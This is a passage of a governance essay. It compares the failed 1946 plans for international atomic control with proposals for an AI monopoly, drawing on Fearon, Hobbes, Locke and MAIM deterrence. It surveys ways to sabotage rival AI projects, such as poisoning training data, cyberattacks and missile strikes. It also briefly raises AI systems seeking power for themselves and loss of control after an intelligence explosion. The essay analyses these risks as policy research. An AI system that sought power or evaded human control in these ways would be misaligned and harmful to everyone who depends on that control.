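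The consultants first looked for a way to ban the bomb and enforce the ban with inspectors, but gave up. Making fuel for power stations involves much of the same work as making bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. A single large uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, checking people as well as meters. Able scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon know less than the people they were inspecting. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat too, which is the distrust Hobbes called diffidence.

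Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant and reactor that could make bomb material, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could keep the safe activities, such as medical research with radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and power stations that ran on "denatured" fuel. The Authority would denature the fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element, which was supposed to make it useless for bombs.

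Under this arrangement, any uranium mine opened by a country would be illegal, so nobody would have to ask why the country had opened it. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". The idea worked only because atomic energy needed uranium and rich deposits were rare. The consultants pointed out that mining could not have served as a warning if people could have made bombs from clay or iron.

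The Authority would have had a narrow mandate and a real monopoly, but hardly any force. The consultants thought that a few United Nations guards could do little to defend its plants against the host country. They wanted to spread the plants among many countries instead, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others could seize theirs and no country would gain a lead. Hobbes would have called this a covenant without a sword. But it had one advantage over his sovereign, because the great powers would be about equally placed if it collapsed.

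Denaturing was the plan's weak point. The consultants admitted that a skilled country could remove the added material. Within weeks there were enough doubts that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called scientists together to review the question, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these negotiations written with AI in mind, that denaturing never worked as the consultants had hoped. Without it, large power stations would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run them as well. One technical mistake could therefore have expanded the Authority's narrow mandate into control of much of the world's nuclear power industry.

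### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet counterproposal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His main addition was a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The consultants had deliberately left out penalties, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

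Baruch also wanted to stop violators from protecting themselves with a veto. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block sanctions, including sanctions against itself. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

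Baruch's reasoning sounds like Hobbes's, but abolishing the veto would not have created a sovereign. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it despite its veto, and that if they were unwilling to fight, a vote would not stop it. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch fixed on an issue with little strategic importance, then talked about it so much in public that he could no longer compromise.

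Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would forbid countries to make, keep or use atomic weapons. They would have three months to destroy existing ones, so the United States would have to destroy its whole arsenal. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He added that the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, could impose sanctions if necessary.

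### The order of the steps

Both governments said they wanted no country to have atomic bombs, but they disagreed about who should give something up first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, then take over the dangerous plants in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the controls were working. Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed first and would discuss controls afterward.

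The two sides faced Hobbes's problem of who disarms first. The stages made it worse because the United States could withdraw after the survey with its bombs intact, but the Soviet Union could not take back what the survey had revealed. The survey might also have shown American bombers where to strike. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

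Negotiating also put American secrets at risk. Acheson's committee estimated that the information the country would have to share during negotiations could save a well-equipped rival up to a year of the five it would otherwise need. Detailed talks might also have revealed how few bombs the United States had.

The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and that Stalin approved the idea on 9 November. But the two sides still disagreed about the veto and the order of the steps. At the end of December the Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had no chance of being adopted, because the Soviet Union could veto it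 in the Security Council.

Probably neither government wanted an agreement by then. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to one with further concessions, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Many of the American scientists who favored international control were busy with the fight in Congress over the domestic Atomic Energy Act. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better negotiating would probably not have helped. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of military power between the two countries.

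Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. If Stalin wanted the bomb whatever Truman did, no inspection scheme could have persuaded him to stop. If he wanted it because he expected Truman to keep his, the two were in a trust game, and a more convincing American offer might have mattered. Stalin would have started a crash program in either case, so the failure of international control does not show whether they were in a trust game.

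### Why the United States did not use force

Without an agreement, the United States could have tried to keep its monopoly by attacking the Soviet program, but it had far fewer bombs than most people imagined. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed there were 196, when there were about 7. The stockpile reached 13 by the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. Secrecy hid the shortage even from the military. Curtis LeMay, an Air Force general, complained that he could not plan properly, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the total in 1947. The military also had trouble assembling and delivering the bombs.

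The United States also did not know where to drop its bombs, because Soviet atomic facilities were scattered and American intelligence was too poor to find them reliably. A strike that missed some of them would have delayed the Soviet bomb but started a general war.

Zaidi and Dafoe give a rough idea of what such a war would have involved. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after demobilizing, while the Western powers had about 775,000 soldiers in continental Europe. The Soviet Union would probably have overrun Europe and parts of Asia and held them for at least a year. The war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or more people in US-allied countries, and tens of thousands of American troops.

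The American public wanted its soldiers home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack was against American principles. Many officials also saw no urgent need to attack. They worried more about Soviet expansion than about a Soviet bomb, and they thought alliances and economic aid could contain that expansion. Public support for a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later, grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

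The timing of the American monopoly counts against the idea that a leader can enforce one. The United States had the fewest bombs when the Soviet program was furthest from building one. By the time the United States had enough to do great damage, its monopoly was almost over.

### Bertrand Russell and the calls for coercion

Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Several generals, including LeMay, favored force. The political writer James Burnham proposed in 1947 that the United States undermine the Soviet state from within, and bomb its military targets if that failed. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot wanted to make Moscow choose between accepting the Baruch Plan and suffering atomic attacks on its atomic facilities. Eliot's plan would have established the sovereignty of an international authority by conquest.

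The philosopher Bertrand Russell was a more surprising supporter, since he had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. He wanted a world government with a monopoly on the main weapons of war and thought the Soviet Union would accept one only under pressure. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he called for the United States to threaten war as part of this plan. A man who heard one of his speeches recalled him going further and saying that a war between two nuclear superpowers was bound to come sooner or later, and that the only way to prevent it was for the United States to launch a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

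Russell later gave conflicting accounts of whether he had supported preventive war. In 1953 he wrote to the American magazine *The Nation* that the story was a Communist invention. When John Freeman asked him about it on BBC television in 1959, he said that it was entirely true and that he did not repent of it. He said he had wanted to use the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan and had expected it to give way, but he conceded that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. He also said that he had forgotten his old opinion when he denied holding it.

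Threatening a war is morally different from starting one, but the difference would have mattered in practice only if Stalin had backed down, and there was little sign that he would. Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to bargain with, but by the end of 1945 he had found that it did not.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The United States found out because one of its aircraft picked up radioactive dust a few days later, although many officials had opposed setting up a program to detect Soviet tests. On 20 September, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

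Other forecasts had been worse. Groves usually said twenty years, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Barnard and colleagues expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The best forecast was one of the earliest, a warning in September 1944 from the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

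Groves made his mistaken forecast believing that the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium and could not use the poorer kind. He was also secretly buying up the world's supply, and in December 1945 he claimed to control 97% of world output. This did not stop the Soviet Union from opening new mines, including some in the parts of Europe its army occupied. Because the buying was secret, few people could check the reasoning behind his forecast, and Truman believed him. Soviet spies had meanwhile passed on information from the American project. Groves had also supported publishing the official American history of the bomb, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a Russian translation printed.

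### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case cannot prove much. But after reviewing 43 works, Hatz argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it shows what is unlikely to work.

Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will see similar AI proposals the same way. They contrast the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. A country that leads in AI and wants an international monopoly may therefore have to give up something valuable early, while it is still able to refuse.

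A shock can make radical ideas respectable, but only briefly. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report came out seven months after Hiroshima, and by mid-1946 the American government had largely lost interest. AI has not yet caused a disaster that everyone could see the same way.

The "red light" could also work for AI, at least in principle. If a treaty banned all training runs above a certain size, as Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors wouldn't have to work out what a run is for. How well this would work depends on what there is to control.

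| | Bomb material in the 1940s | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | A few rich uranium deposits and enormous plants | A few manufacturers | Anyone with a copy can make more |
| Detection | Radiation, and fallout from tests | Large data centers are visible, but chips give off no radiation | A portable drive can hold them |
| Peaceful uses | Mostly hopes for the future | Much of the economy | Much of the economy |
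| What a thief gets | A limited number of bombs | A limited amount of computing | As many copies as the thief has chips to run |

Chips are the closest match for uranium, and several of the works that Hatz reviews propose controlling them for that reason. She notes that model weights have no real nuclear parallel. An Authority could have guarded all its plutonium and known that none was missing, but an AI monopolist might still have its weights after a thief had copied them. Large data centers are hard to hide, but inspectors would still have to find out what was running inside them.

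The leading AI companies have recently been within months of one another, but even a lead that short could give a developer more power to coerce others than the four-year atomic monopoly gave the United States. The United States could not coerce anyone in 1947, largely because it had to build its bombs one at a time. A developer that trains a much better AI system can run many copies of it at once, limited mainly by how many chips it has. If so, American restraint in the 1940s is a poor guide to how an AI monopolist would act, because much of that restraint came from being unable to coerce others.

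Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The later history of the bomb fits this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, was much weaker than the Authority would have been. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, which is far from a monopoly but also far fewer than the dozens that could probably have built them.

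### The peace that followed

The war that Russell's listener remembered him predicting did not come. No country has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945.

On one reading, this shows that the advocates of a monopoly were wrong. Two hostile powers with no sovereign above them survived four decades of rivalry because each could destroy the other. If fear of retaliation was enough to avert nuclear war, a preventive war in 1948 would have killed millions of people needlessly.

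On the other reading, the world avoided nuclear war by luck. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, opposed it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

A long period without nuclear war is only limited evidence that the risk is low, as with the large wars Cirillo and Taleb studied. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2% every year since 1949, the world would have had a 21% chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 93%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be about 81% confident in the lower one. That is a substantial change, but it leaves nearly a one in five chance that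 the risk under deterrence was 2% a year.

Even if deterrence kept the peace between nuclear powers, it may not do so between AI powers. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, extra nuclear weapons add little to its safety, so it can stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. Two AI powers that could badly hurt each other might still have good reason to keep racing, because one side's next system might remove the other's ability to retaliate.

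## How a monopoly could be established, and how the attempt could cause conflict

The United States failed to turn its atomic lead into a lasting monopoly, by agreement or by force. Hobbes thought a sovereign could arise either way. People who fear one another can agree to obey someone, which he called a commonwealth by institution, or they can submit to a conqueror because they fear him, which he called a commonwealth by acquisition.

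Hobbes argues in chapter 20 of *Leviathan* that a government imposed by force binds people as firmly as one they set up by agreement among themselves. People act out of fear in both cases, so if fear made a promise void, nobody would owe obedience to any government. He adds that a conqueror gains the right to rule only when the defeated promise to obey in exchange for their lives and liberty. A captive in chains has promised nothing, so he may break out and even kill his captor.

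John Locke disagreed with Hobbes. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he compared an unjust conqueror to a robber who holds a dagger to a man's throat and makes him sign away his estate. The robber gains no right to the estate, and Locke thought the conqueror gained no right to rule. Hobbes overlooks who causes the danger. A drowning man who promises to pay a passing boatman for rescue fears a danger the boatman did not create. But if the boatman pushed him in, enforcing the promise would encourage other boatmen to do the same.

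Whether countries have agreed to an AI monopoly matters even to someone who cares only about safety. Countries that think they have no obligation to obey the monopolist will keep looking for ways around it, so it will need more inspectors and more force than a body they had agreed to.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a third route, in which nobody intends to create a monopoly. People without a government pay private agencies to protect them. When clients of different agencies quarrel, the agencies may fight, and clients leave an agency that keeps losing. Evenly matched agencies tire of fighting and accept a common judge. Protection is worth less when other people have better protection, so customers want the strongest agency, and the weaker ones decline. Eventually a "dominant protective association" protects almost everyone in an area. It stops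 outsiders from using methods it considers unreliable to enforce their rights against its clients. Nozick thought it owed these outsiders compensation, which it could provide by protecting them too.

All three routes could lead to an AI monopoly. A treaty body such as MAGIC would create one by institution. Aschenbrenner's American project would create one by acquisition if it used its lead to disarm China. Nozick's route resembles Cotra's scenario, in which one company's research gets so far ahead that everyone has to rely on its AI for protection. Under Nozick's view of compensation, a monopolist that forbade other countries to build powerful AI would owe them a share of the benefits.

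Outsiders may struggle to tell which route a developer is on. Chinese officials watching an American company pull ahead could not easily know whether it would merely sell a popular product or whether the US government would later use the technology to disarm China.

### Who gives up power first

A treaty body has to take dangerous AI away from countries that can still refuse. As in the Baruch negotiations, each country may want the others to go first. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows why even a small first concession can seem dangerous. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Advanced chips are like those islands because a country that gives them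 up is weaker in the next round of talks.

Fearon argues that countries go to war over strategic territory only if even the smallest possible transfer would greatly change one side's chance of winning. Two countries could therefore hand over their chips in small, simultaneous lots. If each has a million advanced chips and they transfer 50,000 at a time, a country that cheats in the first round gains a lead of only 1,000,000 to 950,000, and the other can stop. This works less well for knowledge, because a country can't hand over a twentieth of an important training method, and it still knows the method after sharing it.

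In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that the great powers would voluntarily halt at a danger threshold, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking. Without verification, each country would continue its own secret work for fear that the other was doing the same. One remedy they suggest is an AI inspector that examines code on site and reports only whether the facility complies. This could let each country prove compliance while exposing fewer secrets, but both would have to trust the inspector.

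Inspection also has to lead to penalties when it finds violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations. They find few concrete proposals for this, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

### The commitment problem

A leader could instead wait until its AI was strong enough to disarm its rivals by force, but this would give them a reason to attack before it was ready. Fearon asks why rational states fight, since war harms both sides and they would do better to agree on the outcome beforehand, whatever it is. He argues that preventive wars come from a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once it has the advantage.

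Suppose a leader and a rival are dividing a stake worth 1. They are evenly matched now, so if the rival attacks, it wins half the stake on average. It loses 0.2 in the war, which leaves 0.3. If it waits, the leader's AI will reduce the rival's chance of winning a war to 30%, and fighting will then be worth only 0.1 to the rival. The leader will have no reason to offer more than that, so the rival attacks now.

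If the war also leaves the leader 0.2 worse off, the leader too gets only 0.3 by fighting, so both sides would prefer a deal that gives the rival 0.4 and the leader 0.6. The leader might offer this split sincerely, but the rival knows that the leader could later cut the rival's share to 0.1. Only a credible promise of at least 0.3 will prevent the attack.

The leader could also make concessions before the balance shifts. Suppose the time before the shift accounts for a tenth of the value of the stake, and the leader lets the rival have everything during that time. The rival then gets

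0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19,

which is still less than 0.3. Early concessions would prevent the attack only if this period accounted for at least 22% of the total value. A slow shift in power therefore leaves more room for a settlement. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would leave very little.

In Fearon's general model, the rival attacks if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

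Here *p*₁ is the leader's chance of winning a war now, and *p*₂ is its chance after the shift. The rival's cost of war is *c*, and *δ* is the value of each period relative to the one before. In the example, *p*₁ is 0.5, *p*₂ is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.9. All periods together are then worth ten times the first, so a war that costs the rival a fifth of that total has a *c* of 2. The left side is 0.13, which is greater than the right side, 0.02.

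In this model, the rival attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects the leader to attack it later. The rival also understands the leader's motives perfectly, so assurances of good intentions would not help.

A rising state could avoid attack by giving away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains for this reason. An AI leader could share chips or models, or give its rival a veto over the use of its strongest system. But if the rival can enforce such a bargain, the leader has not disarmed it, so the leader would be accepting an agreement in place of conquest.

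The danger is greater if whoever attacks first gains a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. Suppose that whichever of two states attacks first has a 75% chance of winning, and that each state's losses from war equal 20% of the value of what they are fighting over. Attacking first is then worth 55% of that value on average, so each state needs at least 55% to be content with peace, and no division can give both that much.

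This reasoning is close to Hobbes's case for a sovereign, but Fearon doubts that leaders often think this way, and finds that they did not even in July 1914. He thinks fear of growing Russian power made Germany more willing to risk war that summer, though probably not enough to cause the war by itself. The United States considered crippling the Chinese nuclear program in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but did not attack it.

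Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival's AI program. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the program. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over work that seems harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

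States can also fight because they disagree about who is stronger. Before their war of 1904–1905, many Russians looked down on the Japanese army. Japan's leaders knew more about their army's strength, but Russia had no reason to believe their claims. Explaining how they planned to win would also have made winning harder. A developer with a secret AI system is in a similar position, because a demonstration might help rivals copy it or defend against it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a government might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI. It concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, and that the commitment problem contributes more to this risk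 than disagreement about strength does.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of attack could prevent anyone from trying to establish a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the others with AI should expect them to sabotage its project. They have a reason to do so because the state could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them.

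*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the United States and China are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters each from seeking a monopoly on advanced AI. An American Manhattan Project for AI in the desert would be easy to see from space, and many of its top researchers would be Chinese nationals. China would be unlikely to wait for the project to succeed before responding.

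A state could respond to a rival's attempt at a monopoly in escalating steps. It would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, perhaps by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It would then launch open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply. If those failed, it might fire missiles at the data center or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Building data centers underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the work before it was finished.

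Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep MAIM stable. Governments should tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, and build large data centers far from cities. They could agree not to fortify those data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972. Inspectors could help governments tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service. These measures would preserve something like the equality of Hobbes's state of nature, in which nobody is too strong to be hurt.

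Sabotage can deter a state from seeking dominance even if it wouldn't stop every attempt. Suppose a state values its present position at 0.5, dominance at 0.9, and its position after a sabotaged attempt at 0.3. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than one in three, so to deter it, rivals need to be able to find and stop at least two-thirds of such attempts in time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage would remain reliable. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage, even in wars between countries skilled at them, and a well-funded AI project could use its own systems to fix its vulnerabilities. Missiles might then be the only option. If a country wrongly believed that a data center was training a dangerous system, it might fire on the territory of a nuclear power.

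Deterrence also works only if governments believe the threat. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't expect anyone to start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues think such skepticism makes preventive war less likely, but it would also make MAIM a weaker deterrent.

Even if sabotage works at first, it will become less effective as AI development depends less on large data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and hope that states will use the time to develop inspection. Rivals might use that time to train AI systems to prevail over powerful enemies, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that this could encourage the systems to seek power for themselves. They still do not reject deterrence, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater.

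### Whether one Western project would calm the race

Merging the leading Western companies into one project would be a less drastic step than disarming China. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this option in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024). The project would have no Western competitors, although teams within it might still race each other. The merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict.

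Pooling Western chips could speed up development and increase the American lead. The larger lead might reduce racing, since a country that is far ahead can slow down later. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and pooling its chips gains it another six. It could then pause for more than a year without losing its lead. But if China responds by merging its own projects and gains nine months, the American lead shrinks to nine months, less than the 12 it started with.

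Forethought lists other ways the plan could backfire. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, officials might find it politically harder to pause when safety required it.

Merging AI projects into one would also have an uncertain effect on security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government help, so its model weights would probably be harder to steal. But China would have more reason to steal them and might attack earlier, before the defenses were ready. Forethought suggests that the merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than a determined Chinese effort.

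Hadshar and Davidson stress that the overall effect is very unclear, but their best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China, and that governments could limit the harm from racing between Western companies by regulating them. If so, a government that wants to reduce the danger from its own companies would do better to start with rules that apply to all of them.

### Whether a lead can become irreversible

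Even a project that nobody sabotages may not get far enough ahead to establish a monopoly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any level of AI would give its owner control over everyone who has not reached it. Perhaps a state at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Being first would then not be enough, because control would depend on the size of the lead.

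Rivals could stay close to the leading AI developer by stealing its model's weights. On a security scale from 1 to 5, where level 5 means that a company can withstand a top-priority operation by the best-resourced states, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. A rival that cannot steal the weights can sometimes train its own system on the model's answers. A lead in AI might also be slow to produce a military advantage, because military power depends on having many weapons, and slow progress in robotics could delay their manufacture.

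An intelligence explosion might give one actor a large lead that rivals could not close, but it would also make loss of control more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it. Development fast enough to make a lead irreversible could therefore leave nobody in control of the leading system, in which case there would be no human monopoly.

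Solving the technical problem of alignment would not remove all these dangers. An aligned system could still help a malicious group seize power, or give a rival a reason to start a preventive war. Countries would also need new laws and agreements, but lawmaking and diplomacy are harder to speed up than AI research.

Leaders may accept far more risk in a race than they would otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials who see losing an AI race as unacceptable could tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might accept such risks and still lose the race.

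### Planning to act alone

Groups other than governments might also want to stop everyone else from building AGI. Some AI safety researchers have argued that the first careful group to build it would have to carry out a "pivotal act", a single action that changes the world's course, such as disabling the hardware that other AI projects need. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that even planning such an act is harmful, because it makes others hostile to the group planning it.

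In Fearon's model, the rival reacts to what the leader will be able to do. Critch adds that people also react to what a group intends. A company that plans to disable its competitors' chips cannot expect them to share their safety research with it, and a government that learns of the plan may seize the company before it can act. To keep the plan secret, everyone who knew about it would have to stay silent.

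In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he recommends that many people and institutions bring about the change through many smaller acts. He concedes that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

Defenders of pivotal acts reply that cooperation among institutions may be too slow if careless groups can build AGI within two years of the first careful one and any of them could destroy the world. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long the first group's lead would last and how many others could follow. A company that told governments early what it had found might get much of the same protection without acting alone, if those governments could stop the other groups.

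### Whether an early victory could be safer

Some people accept that a race is dangerous but think winning it quickly would be safer than a long one. Aschenbrenner, for example, wanted the United States to use its lead to make AI safer and then set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume both that China would not attack first and that the United States could then intimidate its government or overthrow it without unacceptable harm. The plan also depends on the American government wanting such a regime. They observe that the Trump administration has pursued AI dominance while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

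*In defense of the arms races that end arms races* argues more generally that starting a race can make sense for a side that would win it now, if a worse race is otherwise inevitable. An early race involves weaker technology and can discourage newcomers, and a few competitors can reach agreements more easily than many. The essay suggests that if the United States had kept building up its forces after 1945, it might have stopped the Soviet Union from getting nuclear weapons. Its author later conceded that people could rightly dispute this example, and a commenter objected that most people at the time did not think a worse race was inevitable.

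The essay also argues for working out good AI algorithms while hardware is still too limited for bad ones to do immense harm. That argument has weakened as companies have built enormous data centers. A more cautious version is that a country might deter a race by showing that it could win one, without racing. But if rivals do not believe its advantage will last, the demonstration may make them race harder, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik made the United States do.

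The value of an early victory depends on how long parity would otherwise last. Suppose parity carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. A race to a monopoly carries a one-time risk of 20%, followed by a risk of 0.1% a year, which includes the risk that the monopolist abuses its power. Over 20 years the race is more dangerous, with a total risk of about 22% compared with 18% under parity. Over 50 years it is safer, with 24% compared with 39%. The total risks are equal after about 25 years. If agreements between the rivals halved the yearly risk under parity, the race would become safer only after about 56 years.

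These figures assume that the winner becomes a monopolist. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks what a country would do with its lead if it got AGI a year before China. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale or bomb them, which might start a war. It could also share its technology with China, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth while China caught up. Without a plan that its government would carry out, the winner could take all the risks of a race and end up back at parity. In the example above, its total risk over 25 years would then be 38%, compared with 22% if it had never raced.

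## The objection that the sovereign would be worse than anarchy

Even if someone established an AI monopoly without starting a war, the monopolist could be more dangerous than the rivals it replaced. John Locke made this objection to absolute rulers in general.

Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government*, accepted that life without government can go badly, because people who judge their own disputes favor themselves and their friends and punish their enemies too harshly. A government solves this problem by giving everyone a common judge. But in section 13 he writes that absolute monarchs "are but men", and a ruler whom nobody may question is also a judge in his own case. In the state of nature, someone who judges wrongly at least has to answer to everyone else.

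Locke concludes that an absolute ruler is still in a state of nature with his subjects. If he robs one of them, the victim has no one on earth to appeal to and is worse off than people in the ordinary state of nature, who may defend themselves.

In section 93 of the Second Treatise, Locke grants that absolute rulers provide courts to settle quarrels between their subjects, but he doubts that they do it out of love. He compares them to owners of working animals, who stop the animals from injuring one another because they profit from their labor. If the subjects ask what protects them from the ruler, the ruler treats the question as rebellion. Locke thinks that submitting to such a ruler for protection from other people is as foolish as guarding against polecats and foxes and then looking for safety among lions.

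Locke makes the same point in section 137, where he says he would rather face the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men than that of one man who commands 100,000. The commander's will may be no better than anyone else's, but he has 100,000 times the force. People who submit to him have "disarmed themselves, and armed him".

Suppose each of Locke's 100,000 men has a 1% chance of being hostile to a villager in any year. If the men act separately, the villager has about 1,000 enemies every year. If they obey a commander who has the same 1% chance of being hostile, the villager has no enemies in 99 years out of 100 and 100,000 in the other year. The average is 1,000 either way. Locke fears the year when all 100,000 are hostile, which no villager could survive. Hobbes would answer that 1,000 separate enemies would probably kill the villager before that year came.

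Locke's comparison assumes that one man acting alone can do only limited harm. If each of Locke's 100,000 men had a weapon like Bostrom's easy nukes, each would be as deadly as a ruler, and facing one ruler would be much safer than facing all of them. Locke's objection is therefore weakest if the alternative to a monopoly is thousands of people holding AI that could cause a catastrophe. It is stronger if the alternative is five or ten regulated developers, because a monopoly then removes only a few dangerous actors and makes the remaining one more powerful.

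### Hobbes's answer

Hobbes thought that even the worst government is milder than civil war. He believed people fail to see this because passion and self-love act like magnifying glasses, making every small tax look like a great grievance. Most people also lack moral and political science, which he compared to a telescope that would let them see the distant miseries the taxes prevent.

Hobbes admitted that a king can take everything a subject owns to enrich a favorite, and called this a great and inevitable inconvenience. But he thought an assembly could do the same, and would have more favorites to enrich. His examples of oppression are mostly about money, and the twentieth-century genocides make it much harder to believe that no government is as bad as a civil war.

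Hobbes also argued that limiting the ruler would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning as a regress. If a higher authority decides whether the ruler has gone too far, either that authority has limits too, and someone must judge whether it has exceeded them, or it has no limits and is the real sovereign. The same difficulty would arise for inspectors who are supposed to restrain an AI monopolist. The monopolist could ignore them unless they were able to overpower it, in which case people would have to worry about the inspectors.

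Locke would stop the regress by relying on the people. He wanted an assembly to make the laws and its members to live under them. If the assembly betrayed its trust, the people could remove it. He thought early communities had often given power to one good man without setting any conditions, and had learned to want parliaments when "successors of another stamp" took over. An AI monopoly could follow the same course, since even unusually careful founders would not run it forever.

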